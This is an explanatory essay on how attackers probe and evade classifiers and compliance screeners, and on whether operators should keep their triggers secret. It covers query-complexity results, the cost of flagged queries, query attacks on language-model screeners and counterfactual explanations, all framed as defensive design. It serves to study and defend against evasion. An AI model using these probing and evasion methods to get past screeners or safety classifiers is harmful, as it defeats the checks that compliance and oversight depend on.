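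Lowd and Meek tested their theory on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. They set each filter to flag 10% of legitimate email. The simulated attacker worked from a list of either 23,000 or 1,000 English words, and the researchers ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and list. In 16% of trials against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a word whose presence changed the verdict, and the published figures exclude those trials. In more than half of the remaining trials, the attacker found a message that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. The worst result was 50% more, compared with the theorem's limit of 100%.

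The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, and one trial took almost 6.5 million. On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek concluded that their algorithms were practical. That is plausible for a spammer who can send test messages to a dummy account, but nobody can submit 9,000 research proposals to a university. Attackers could need fewer queries than these, though, because Lowd and Meek chose methods that were easy to analyse and expected knowledge of the subject to reduce the number significantly.

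Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to a larger family, which contains every classifier whose flagged or cleared region is convex, including all linear ones. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a ring. Rademacher and Goyal had proved in *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009) that learning a convex region can take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can still find a near-minimal evasion with polynomially many queries, without learning most of the boundary.

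That result depends on how the attacker measures cost. Suppose a classifier with a convex flagged region uses 100 features. The attacker knows the minimal cost to within a factor of 1,000 and will accept a result 50% above it. If the cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, 1,000 queries are always enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100. If the cost is the straight-line distance between the two submissions, the minimum for D features and a tolerance of ε is:

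[(1 + ε)² ÷ ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

With these numbers it is 1.8⁴⁹, or about three trillion. A designer can't rely on that protection, because the attacker's aims determine the cost measure. For spam, Nelson and colleagues consider the sum of changes the natural measure.

If the cleared region is the convex one, the number of queries their method needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. Later algorithms reduced this to nearly the square for a closely related problem. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves that even methods that make random choices can't do much better in the worst case, and that accepting a rougher answer doesn't help. For 100 features, the fifth power is ten billion and the square is 10,000, but these aren't actual query counts because growth rates omit constant factors.

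Designers can make a screener's boundary harder to map by adding terms and rules, but a boundary too complicated to map may still be easy to evade. Features that the attacker can't change, such as a collaborator's verified institution, are more useful. Nelson and colleagues represent these by assigning an infinite cost to changing them. If every prohibited project has a feature of this kind that triggers escalation by itself, rewording the proposal won't get it cleared.

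Both papers assume conditions that favor the attacker. The classifier never changes and always gives the same answer to the same input. The attacker knows which features it uses and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may see only some responses and must send legitimate objects, such as an email someone could write. These assumptions make the upper bounds optimistic for the attacker. The lower bounds are more reliable, since an attacker who knows less or has fewer options needs at least as many queries in the worst case.

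### The price of a flagged submission

All these results count queries as though each cost the same. That is reasonable if the attacker pays a fixed fee per submission, but in a compliance office a cleared proposal attracts no attention and an escalated one puts the applicant's name in front of an officer. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting the two separately:

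cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

A query is flagged if the classifier labels it bad, correctly or not. Researchers had designed existing attacks on image classifiers to use few queries in total, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of those queries were flagged.

They estimated from the published rules of social media platforms that one account could make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photos to one album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. They call the estimate an educated guess because platforms disclose little about their filters.

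Counting only flagged queries, rather than all queries, can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, one attack needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172, while another needed 311, of which it flagged 79. The first needed fewer queries, but if each account could receive only seven flags, it would use up about 25 accounts and the second about 12. If a combined measure counts each flag as at least roughly one extra query, the second attack ranks better overall.

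*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that attacks like these are still unrealistic against a monitored system, because even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. In an office that handles a few dozen proposals a week, ten might be enough. But flags hinder the attacker only if somebody acts on them. The company running the commercial filter charged the same for every query and expected to receive sexual images, so it had no reason to ban the researchers.

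The same distinction changes the minimums for mapping. De Bonis (2016), in *Constraining the Number of Positive Responses*, studied group testing in which positive results are harmful in themselves. Her example is checking sealed radioactive sources for leaks, where every positive test exposes staff to radiation. If an attacker makes t submissions and can afford at most y escalations, the number of possible sequences of verdicts is C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, y). That total must be at least as large as the number of possible trigger sets. For the office's five triggers among 1,000 terms, her inequality gives these minimums:

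| Most escalations the attacker can afford | Fewest submissions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 999 |
| 7 | 239 |
| 10 | 93 |
| 15 | 53 |
| No limit | 43 |

De Bonis also proved that some methods come close to her limit, so the trade-off does not come from a weakness in the calculation. An attacker limited to five escalations can do little better than test the terms one at a time. The table applies to methods that always succeed, but a lucky attacker could finish sooner.

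Judging by these numbers, an office should watch escalations at least as closely as submissions. Under a cap of 100 submissions, an attacker who could risk ten escalations could still learn the trigger, but one who could risk only five would need almost 1,000 submissions. The office has to count by person, or by group if it knows people are working together. If ten applicants draw one escalation each and pool their results, none of them looks unusual. The office also has to allow for honest researchers in sensitive fields, whose proposals may contain a trigger every time.

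### Screeners built on language models

A screener that uses a language model may respond to the meaning of a passage, its tone, or the combination of two harmless sentences, rather than to five triggers from a vocabulary of 1,000 terms. Nobody knows how many decision rules it could be following, so nobody can calculate how many bits a complete map of its triggers would take. The number is presumably enormous, but that gives little protection, because an attacker can get one prompt cleared without a map.

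The theorems about evasion don't apply directly either. They need features that the attacker knows and can adjust separately, and regions with a simple, convex shape. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and an attacker can't set one of those numbers without affecting others. The prompts it clears may not form a convex region. Nelson and colleagues left open whether their results extend to classifiers that work in such a transformed space, and they said that turning a desired set of features back into a real message is generally difficult.

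It is also hard to define how much an edit sets the attacker back. Counting changed words makes sense for a spammer who has to keep a product's name. But a paraphrase can change every word of a prompt and keep its purpose, so an edit that the theory treats as a large loss may barely hurt the attacker. Changing "with" to "without" counts as only one changed word, but it may ruin the request.

Decisions can also vary between runs and between models, as the scores for the bioRxiv papers did. Lowd and Meek listed noisy classifiers and classifiers that change over time among their open questions. An update might make an attacker's knowledge useless, but the new version might also allow prompts that the old one stopped.

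The limit on how much a response can reveal still holds, because it depends only on the number of responses an attacker can tell apart. A language model that returns only "cleared" or "escalated" reveals at most one bit per response, however complicated its reasoning. If it also writes a paragraph of explanation, the limit is far higher. Much of that paragraph may be polite filler, so a better measure is the response's mutual information with the answer to the attacker's question, which is the average amount by which seeing the response reduces the attacker's uncertainty about that answer.

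Kaneko and Baldwin tried to derive a general law for attacks on language models from this quantity. In their main theorem, they claim that an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε) ÷ I queries, where I is the mutual information per response. This can't be right in general, because one error-free answer settles a yes/no question completely, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven answers to reduce the error to 1%. Their formula for K possibilities, which gave the figure of 71 for the office, is based on Fano's inequality, a standard result, and doesn't have this problem.

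Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They attacked seven language models and varied how much of each model's output the attacker could use. Attackers who adapted to earlier responses needed about 1,000 queries when they had only the answer text, about 100 when they also had the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they had its visible reasoning. Across models, doubling the estimated information per response roughly halved the number of queries. Attackers who didn't adapt gained no such benefit.

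Kaneko and Baldwin attacked models that produce long answers. A screener that returns only a verdict gives an attacker much less information, so their figure of a thousand queries doesn't apply to it. Their comparison is most relevant to screeners that show applicants a numerical score or the model's reasoning, because adding that information let the attacks succeed with far fewer queries.

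## The argument for keeping triggers secret

If the invented office published its five terms, an attacker would get for nothing what dozens of submissions might otherwise reveal. The case for secrecy starts there, and it has four premises:

1. Attackers would use information about triggers.
2. The information would save them submissions or help them avoid detection.
3. Honest applicants can comply with the rules without it.
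4. The operator can in fact keep it secret.

If all four premises hold, the operator should withhold its triggers. But a premise can be true of one trigger and false of another in the same tool. The argument might justify hiding the five terms but not the office's check on collaborators' institutions.

### Would attackers use the information?

Malware authors paid Scan4You for years to learn whether antivirus products would flag their files, so some attackers would use a list of triggers if the office published one. But disclosure helps attackers only if it adds to what they know, and governments already publish their export-control and sanctions lists. An attacker who has read those lists will avoid the obvious terms whether or not the office discloses them.

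In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a model for deciding when disclosure helps security. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's page *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "no security through obscurity", used by computer-security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. Swire argued that each is right in some conditions, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

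| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a map of a minefield is a military case, because it would help an attacker cross and the defenders would learn nothing. Publishing the code of an encryption program is usually an open-source case, because outside experts can find its flaws and every user can install the repair.

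As long as only one office uses the five terms, they are a military case, in which disclosure helps attackers but not defenders. The officers already know the terms, and nobody else has a screener to improve. If fifty universities shared the list, publishing it would still help attackers, but experts could also point out missing terms, which all fifty could add. Someone would then have to weigh that benefit against the help to attackers.

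Swire's outline also mentions deterrence. An applicant who learns that the office looks up every foreign institution may decide not to try. That is plausible for a check the applicant can't get around, but a list of words is unlikely to deter anyone who can use different ones.

### What would attackers save?

An attacker with one escalated proposal may need only about five submissions to find the word that triggered the escalation. If so, keeping the list secret seems hardly worth the trouble it causes everyone else.

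Publishing the list would spare an attacker the risk of escalations as well as the work of making submissions. An attacker who can risk only five escalations needs about 1,000 submissions to learn the whole list if it is secret, and none if it is published. Secrecy therefore most benefits operators that notice escalations and act on them.

Swire similarly argued that secrecy loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one, and share what they learn. For example, a covered pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees that person fall will walk around it. Swire thought these conditions were common in computer security, where attackers can repeatedly test firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms with little effort.

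*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), from the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that Swire's model ranks its factors only as high or low. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire considered secrecy very useful in surveillance. People who don't know their calls are monitored learn nothing about the listener by making another call.

Whether a word list is worth keeping secret depends on where it is used. Secrecy can be worthwhile at a university office, which sees few proposals from each applicant and knows who sent them. A free online checker that requires no registration lets anyone submit text as often as they like, so someone might work out its secret list in an afternoon.

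An operator can restore a secret's value by changing it, but only after noticing that attackers have learned it. In a draft posted to a mailing list, Swire wrote that there was no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, replied that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked their computer. If the office's five terms leaked, the officers would see only ordinary proposals that contained none of them.

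### Can honest applicants comply without it?

People can deliberately meet a standard only if they know it, and in export control the standard is the law, which is public. Whether a project needs a licence depends on the regulations, not on the words a tool matches. If the tool escalates a harmless proposal, an officer reads and clears it, and the applicant loses some time.

This reply is weaker when no human reads the submission after the screener stops it. It also fails when the screener's rule is the standard. For example, no statute defines a good credit risk, so a borrower who wants to become one has to know or guess how the lender's score works. Some operators are also legally required to give reasons, which limits what they can withhold.

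Researchers study this problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled it as a game between two players. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and then a "Contestant" may change their features before the Jury classifies them. Each change has a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and refusal is worth −1, so moving from refusal to acceptance gains 2. A Contestant with features x will change them to y only if:

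cost(x, y) < 2

The paper's example is a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. The number of books then stops predicting which children will do well, because buying them costs less than a place at the school is worth.

Hardt and colleagues wanted classifiers that would work even when everyone knew the rule. They wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from decisions. But they allowed that secrecy might sometimes be necessary. Their method models how people will respond to the rule and makes it stricter to compensate. On spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method outperformed a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers changed their messages only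 a little.

### How secrecy can make a screener less accurate

Suppose a screener scores 100 applicants on their paperwork, and their original scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Those who originally score at least 51 are qualified. Any applicant will do extra work to raise their score by up to 20 points if they expect it to get them cleared, but this work doesn't make an unqualified applicant qualified.

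If the operator publishes a threshold of 51, the 20 applicants who scored 31 to 50 will raise their scores to 51 and get through, so the operator publishes 71 instead. Every qualified applicant can reach 71 and no unqualified one can, so all 100 decisions are correct.

Suppose the operator hides the threshold of 71 and applicants guess that it is 70. Those who scored 50 to 69 raise their scores to 70, and the applicant who already had 70 does nothing. The screener refuses them all, including 20 qualified applicants, because the guess was one point too low. If applicants guess 75 instead, the screener refuses only four qualified applicants, those who scored 51 to 54 and thought they could not reach the threshold.

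| Real threshold | What applicants believe | Qualified but refused | Unqualified but cleared | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 71 (published) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 71 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 71 | 75 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| 51 | No idea, so they change nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 51 (leaked) | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Secrecy does better if the operator keeps the threshold at 51 and applicants have no idea what it is, because nobody games the score and nobody qualified has to do extra work. Publishing a threshold of 71 makes 20 qualified applicants work for a clearance they already deserved, a burden that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also describes. However, the secret threshold stops working once it leaks.

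Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, named the loss from hiding a rule the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

In the example, hiding the rule makes decisions 20 percentage points less accurate when applicants guess 70. Hiding the rule can also make decisions more accurate.

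Ghalme and colleagues proved that keeping a rule secret increases its error rate whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose a published rule gets 5% of decisions wrong and hiding it changes 12% of outcomes. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

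They then simulated borrowers responding to a lender's rule, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each borrower tried to infer the rule from a sample of other people's results. When the samples were small, keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each borrower had seen 4,096 results, far more than any real borrower would see. Secrecy also favoured people with many contacts, since they had more results to learn from. The lender refused roughly half of the qualified borrowers who had very small samples and would have got a loan under a published rule.

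Ghalme and colleagues simulated these borrowers' reactions and treated Prosper's own risk scores as the truth about who would repay. Their result also depends on comparing a hidden rule with the same rule published, and that rule was built to withstand gaming. They acknowledge that an operator with a different, hidden rule can sometimes do better than the best published one.

The paper's more important result for security is that, in its model, hiding a rule never clears anyone whom the published rule would have stopped. People who know the rule never miss a worthwhile chance to pass, so secrecy can only change an outcome from cleared to refused. Hiding the rule may still lead the operator to refuse more honest people.

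The price of opacity gives equal weight to wrongly refusing a borrower and wrongly approving one. A company that makes DNA to order might accept delays for many customers to avoid one dangerous shipment. A positive price of opacity gives that company a reason to offer honest customers a quick human review, but it doesn't show that publishing the rule would be safer.

### Telling applicants part of the rule

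An operator can also publish partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) studied an operator that announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Applicants start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is, then use the announcement to narrow down the possibilities.

In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only applicants with at least 1.9 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs exactly as much as clearance is worth. If the operator publishes its rule, the best threshold is 2, but 45% of decisions are still wrong because everyone above 1 finds it worthwhile to reach 2.

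Now suppose the operator says only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Applicants below 1.9 don't go as far as 2, because the extra 10% chance of passing isn't worth the last stretch. Those above 1.9 do go to 2. The real threshold is 2, so every decision is correct. But the scheme depends on applicants being badly wrong about the likely threshold, and it would stop working once a few of them compared results.

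Cohen and colleagues also proved that, when applicants differ on a single score, revealing nothing stops at least as many unqualified people as full disclosure does, while full disclosure wrongly refuses no more people than any other policy. An operator's choice therefore depends partly on which error it fears more. The researchers also found a case in which partial disclosure stopped more unqualified people than either full disclosure or none.

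*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) drops the assumption of shared beliefs. In its model, applicants know the possible rules but not how likely each one is, and they make a change only if it would get them cleared under every possible rule. For example, an employer might announce that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both, which is easiest for someone who is already good at both.

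On artificial data, their classifier was 88.4% accurate when applicants knew the rule, 94.5% when the operator announced two possible rules, and 99.2% when it announced three. They designed this data to show how ambiguity can help, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much real screeners would benefit. Hiding only the threshold was much less useful. They proved that doing so can discourage some gaming but can't raise the best achievable accuracy above what the classifier would reach if nobody gamed it.

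Hikri and Rosenfeld also used US census data on employment, again with simulated behaviour. When they trained a classifier on the assumption that everyone would know the rule and then made the rule ambiguous, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, which is no better than chance because the data was balanced. Classifiers trained to account for ambiguity improved as the permitted amount increased, up to a point. An operator can't assume that a rule designed for publication will work as well once it is hidden.

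Hiding a rule gets harder over time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule but know earlier ones, as students know last year's admission cut-offs. Applicants who can't pass a public rule have no reason to change their features, so the operator can learn from their real ones. If the rule is hidden, they may change their features to suit an old rule, and the operator then learns from misleading data.

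Shao and colleagues proved that this can multiply the operator's mistakes. One of the factors is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and higher when applicants give more weight to older rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. These are worst-case results for operators that don't randomise, so an ordinary operator may make far fewer mistakes.

The invented office could partially disclose its five triggers by publishing a list of 50 sensitive terms that includes them. An honest applicant who used any of the 50 could attach an explanation in advance. But narrowing the candidates to 50 would roughly halve the minimum number of verdicts an attacker needs to identify the five. An attacker would also be less cautious than Hikri and Rosenfeld's applicants, because someone who can submit again doesn't need to satisfy every possible rule on the first attempt.

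### Can the operator keep triggers secret?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can't redesign its cipher every time someone captures a codebook or a machine, but it can change a key quickly.

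The principle permits some secrecy. Swire's outline includes a warning against disclosing private keys, passwords or safe combinations. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that Swire still treated disclosure as all or nothing, even though its supporters had never wanted to disclose everything. A designer who applies the principle to a screener has to decide which part of the screener is the key.

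The list of triggers lacks two properties of a good key, although it seems the obvious candidate. An observer learns practically nothing about a good cipher's key from the cipher's ordinary use, however many messages they collect, but an applicant can learn something about the office's list from every verdict. The owner of a key can also replace it with any other at no loss. The office chose its five terms because they appear in projects that may need a licence, so it can't replace them with unrelated words.

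A threshold is easier to change, but a change that reduces misses adds false alarms, and vice versa. An attacker who can control the score of each submission can also find the threshold easily. If there are 100 possible thresholds, seven verdicts are enough, because each one can rule out about half of the remaining values.

A screener's closest equivalent to a cipher's key is a random choice. Suppose the office sends 2% of otherwise cleared proposals to an officer and makes a fresh random draw for each one. It can publish that rate, and an applicant who knows every earlier draw still can't predict the next. But the draw protects less than a cipher's key, which covers every message, because an officer would see only one in fifty of the prohibited proposals that would otherwise be cleared. A screener that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would therefore need other defences that still work when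 attackers know about them, such as verified metadata.

Screeners that depend on other secrets can fail in the way the principle predicts. The Rapiscan Secure 1000 is a full-body X-ray scanner that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used at airports from 2009 until 2013. Its manufacturer and the government withheld information that outsiders needed to evaluate it properly, arguing that it might help attackers. For *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (2014), Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues bought one on eBay, complete with manuals and detailed schematics. The seller had acquired it at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe.

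The researchers first played a naive attacker, who hides a weapon without taking the scanner into account. The scanner performed well, as a prototype had in a government laboratory's tests in 1991. They then played an adaptive attacker, who knows how the machine works, runs test scans, and adjusts to the results. This time they hid guns, knives and simulated explosives from the scanner.

Mowery and colleagues concluded that keeping the scanner's details secret hadn't helped. Critics without access to a scanner had already used public information to propose ways of defeating it, and the researchers confirmed that several worked. The official evaluations they reviewed don't appear to have considered attackers who adapt. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, argued in UC San Diego's *Researchers find security flaws in backscatter X-ray scanners* that rigorous, public, independent testing should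 replace or supplement secret testing.

The study has limits. The unit dated from about 2006, and airports used a different version. Mowery and colleagues also said they couldn't rule out the TSA's claim that such scanners were the best available option for screening passengers.

One of the researchers' findings supports a narrower kind of secrecy. The scanner often detected their first attempts at a new method, and they made the methods reliable only by testing and refining them on it. They concluded that keeping the machine away from attackers might work even if its design were public. They also left a few details out of their paper so that readers without a scanner couldn't reliably repeat the attacks. But they doubted that stricter controls on sales would be enough, because at least one other unit was on sale on eBay for months.

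Attackers can similarly practise on screening software that is on general sale. Even without a copy, they can pool their results. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit agency. Attackers would find this harder, though, because they usually can't recruit openly.

### Which triggers the argument covers

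The costs in strategic classification help to show when secrecy can stop an attacker. Let g be what clearance is worth to the attacker, c the cost of removing a trigger they know about, and p the cost of finding it by probing, including the risk of getting caught. A published trigger stops the attacker if c is greater than g. A hidden one stops them if c + p is greater than g. Secrecy therefore makes the difference only when:

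c < g < c + p

Suppose clearance is worth 100 to an attacker, and replacing a word costs 5. If the word is public, the attacker replaces it. If it is hidden and probing costs 40, the attacker pays 45 in total and still comes out ahead. If probing costs 150, secrecy stops the attacker. But ten attackers who share that cost pay 15 each, and secrecy no longer stops any of them. (The calculation ignores lucky guesses and assumes that attackers know the costs in advance.)

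| Trigger | Does the argument for secrecy cover it? |
|---|---|
| Specific terms and patterns that outsiders couldn't easily guess | Yes, while probing is expensive and the list hasn't leaked |
| Terms taken directly from a public control list | Barely, because attackers can guess them |
| Declared metadata, such as a country typed into a form | Weakly, because the obvious answers are easy to guess and to change |
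| Verified metadata, such as a confirmed institution | Usually not, because changing them costs the attacker too much |
| The threshold | Weakly, because a few verdicts may reveal it |
| The random draw for the next check | Yes, although the operator can publish the rate |
| The law or concern behind a trigger | No, because honest applicants need it to comply |

Some content triggers, like verified metadata, can be disclosed with little harm. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer can reword everything else, but the message can't deliver the malware without the link. The operator therefore loses little by announcing that it looks for such links, provided the spammer can't disguise them.

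The argument also doesn't cover secrecy that serves only a commercial purpose. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire separated an organisation's security reasons for secrecy from its competitive ones. A software company may hide its word list so that rivals can't copy it, but that doesn't show that publishing the list would help an attacker. Lists whose entries are dangerous in themselves, such as hazardous DNA sequences, need a separate argument.

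## Reporting findings without optimisation guidance

An operator that keeps its triggers secret still has to tell people something about its findings. When the invented compliance office escalates a proposal, the applicant wants to know why the funder hasn't received it, and the officer needs to know what to look for. Someone outside the university may also want to check that the office treats applicants fairly.

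The office can give these readers its findings without optimisation guidance. A finding is the screener's conclusion and the rule or concern it relates to. Optimisation guidance is information about which changes to a submission would alter the verdict or lower the risk score.

Suppose a researcher wants to work with a university abroad to build thermal cameras for counting deer. One of the office's five triggers is "focal plane array", the name for the grid of sensors inside such a camera. A complete report on the proposal would have six parts.

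| Part | In this report | What an honest applicant gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Escalated | Can plan for a delay | Learns that the proposal contains a trigger |
| Rule concerned | Export Administration Regulations | Can read the law and prepare for a licence | Little, if the rule is broad |
| Evidence | A paragraph about the camera; the collaborator's institution | Can explain the paragraph or correct the record | A smaller part of the text to search |
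| Matched trigger | "focal plane array" | Can see at once whether it is a false alarm | A term to avoid in every future proposal |
| Score | 20 out of 100, where anything above 0 causes escalation | A rough idea of how serious the concern is | A way to tell whether an edit helped |
| Reversing change | Without this term, the proposal would clear | A quick way past a false alarm | The finished edit |

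A finding consists of the verdict and the rule behind it. Stating which change would reverse the verdict is optimisation guidance by definition. Naming the matched trigger is nearly as useful to an attacker, who only has to find another word for it. A score helps an attacker when a proposal contains several triggers, because removing one of three leaves the verdict unchanged, but a fall in the score from 60 to 40 shows that the edit worked.

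The office can disclose evidence that it has verified and that an attacker can't easily change, such as the institution it has on record for the applicant, because this gives an attacker very little. Pointing to a paragraph narrows the search for the trigger, so the office can keep that kind of evidence for its own staff.

Even the rule can reveal too much if the office states it too precisely. Finding the one trigger among a proposal's 20 vocabulary terms normally takes at least five verdicts. But if the terms fall evenly under five headings of the control list and the office names the heading, only four candidates remain, and two verdicts can identify the trigger. The first message to the applicant should therefore name only the regulations. An officer can name the heading later, after reading the proposal and deciding that the project falls under it.

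### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made the best-known case for telling people what would reverse a decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. They call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change in the facts that would have produced a different result. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the lender's model works.

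Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a different one. They proposed giving a counterfactual for every automated decision, favourable or not. Ideally, each counterfactual would change as little as possible. They describe the method as giving "a minimal amount of information capable of altering a decision", which is also what someone trying to evade a screener wants.

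The mathematics is the same too. Let x be the original application, x′ a changed one, f(x′) the model's score for the changed one, and y′ the score the applicant would like. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score far from the desired one. The second, d, measures how far the changed application is from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program increases it until the score is close enough to y′. The result is roughly the smallest change that achieves the desired score.

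Finding a counterfactual is almost the same problem that Lowd and Meek's spammer faces, which is to get a message past a filter while giving up as little as possible. If the distance d measures what the attacker gives up, the counterfactual is the attacker's best evasion. Lowd and Meek's simulated attackers needed thousands of queries to get near it, whereas a screener that offers counterfactual explanations includes it in the reply.

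Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier label it differently. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name" and see the overlap with their own work as an advantage, because they can borrow efficient methods from that research. They also note that attacks on images usually make tiny changes to a great many pixels, while a useful explanation changes only a few facts so that a person can follow it. If the screener reads text, changing only a few facts also makes the explanation more useful to an attacker, since a writer can easily change two words but would struggle to make two hundred tiny adjustments.

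Such an explanation can directly help someone evade a classifier. In the earlier work that Wachter and colleagues consider closest to theirs, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page "adult" by identifying words whose removal would change the label. The owner of a medical site could use this explanation to show that the classifier had made a mistake, but the owner of a pornographic site could remove the words to avoid the label.

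A counterfactual explanation does less harm if the applicant can act on it only by changing their actual circumstances. A lender that checks payslips loses little by disclosing that an income of £45,000 is enough, since the applicant has to earn the money. If the lender accepts whatever income the applicant types, a dishonest applicant learns from the same explanation which number to enter.

For the camera project, "without the term 'focal plane array', this proposal would clear" suggests a change to the text that lets the project carry on as before. Advice on how to comply would suggest changing the project itself. For example, it might not need a licence if the cameras and their designs stayed in the United States and nobody abroad had access to them. This advice has to come from the officer, because a tool that only matches words has no information about where the cameras will go.

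Other ways of offering counterfactuals would be easier for attackers to exploit. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could promise to grant the desired result if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set time. If the operator of a compliance screener made that promise about wording, it would have to clear a prohibited project after one edit. Wachter and colleagues also say their method is compatible with Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's proposal to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects. That might be reasonable for a credit score based on verified records, but adding such a feature to a compliance screener would mean deliberately building an oracle.

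### One report for three readers

The applicant with the camera project could receive this message:

> An export-control officer is reviewing your proposal because it may involve technology that falls under the Export Administration Regulations. We have not concluded that you have broken any rule. Please tell us what equipment and technical information the project will use, who will have access to them, and in which countries. Our records list your collaborator's institution as the one named below. Please tell us if that is wrong. If you disagree with the officer's decision, you can ask a second officer to review it.

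In the message, the office states the verdict, the rule and one piece of evidence, and asks for facts about the project. It should send the same questions to every applicant whose proposal it escalates. If it asked this applicant about sensors and another about lasers, the questions would reveal much of what it had left out of the message.

The officer needs more detail, including the matched term. Without that term, the officer would have to search the whole proposal to find out why the tool flagged it, and might not notice that "focal plane array" appeared only in a footnote about a telescope. The officer also needs the exact control list entry, because the decision depends on it.

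Regulators who use detection tools have similar needs. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside European regulators on deceptive design, such as false countdown timers or websites with no visible way to refuse tracking. Many academic tools name the deceptive pattern they find, but the interviewees said this label was of limited use until someone connected it to a provision of the law. The paper's title quotes one of them, an official at a consumer protection agency.

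An outside auditor instead has to find out how the office treats applicants as a whole. This requires the full list of triggers and a large sample of cases, but not the applicants' names.

| Part | Applicant | Officer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a large sample |
| Rule concerned | The regulations | The exact entry on the control list | The exact entry |
| Evidence | Verified facts about people and institutions | The relevant passage as well | Full files, without names |
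| Matched trigger | No | Yes | Yes, with the whole list |
| Score | No | Only if it helps order the queue | Yes, with the threshold |
| Reversing change | No | No | Yes, in tests on copies |

The report to the officer omits the change that would reverse the finding, because that information doesn't help the officer decide about the project, and a helpful officer might pass it on. It would be natural to tell a colleague close to a deadline, "Just take that phrase out and resubmit," but doing so would defeat the purpose of the report.

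An auditor has a legitimate use for changes that reverse the tool's decision. To see whether the tool treats collaborators from one country more harshly, the auditor can copy 500 cleared proposals, change only the country, and count how many the tool now escalates. An attacker would want the same sort of information, so the auditor should run the test inside the office and publish only the totals.

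### Where the law draws the line

A bank in the United States that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids the bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. A customer who knew only that the report existed could still move the money or destroy records. The bank may close the account, and the customer may guess why. But an innocent customer has no chance to explain a transaction that the bank has misunderstood.

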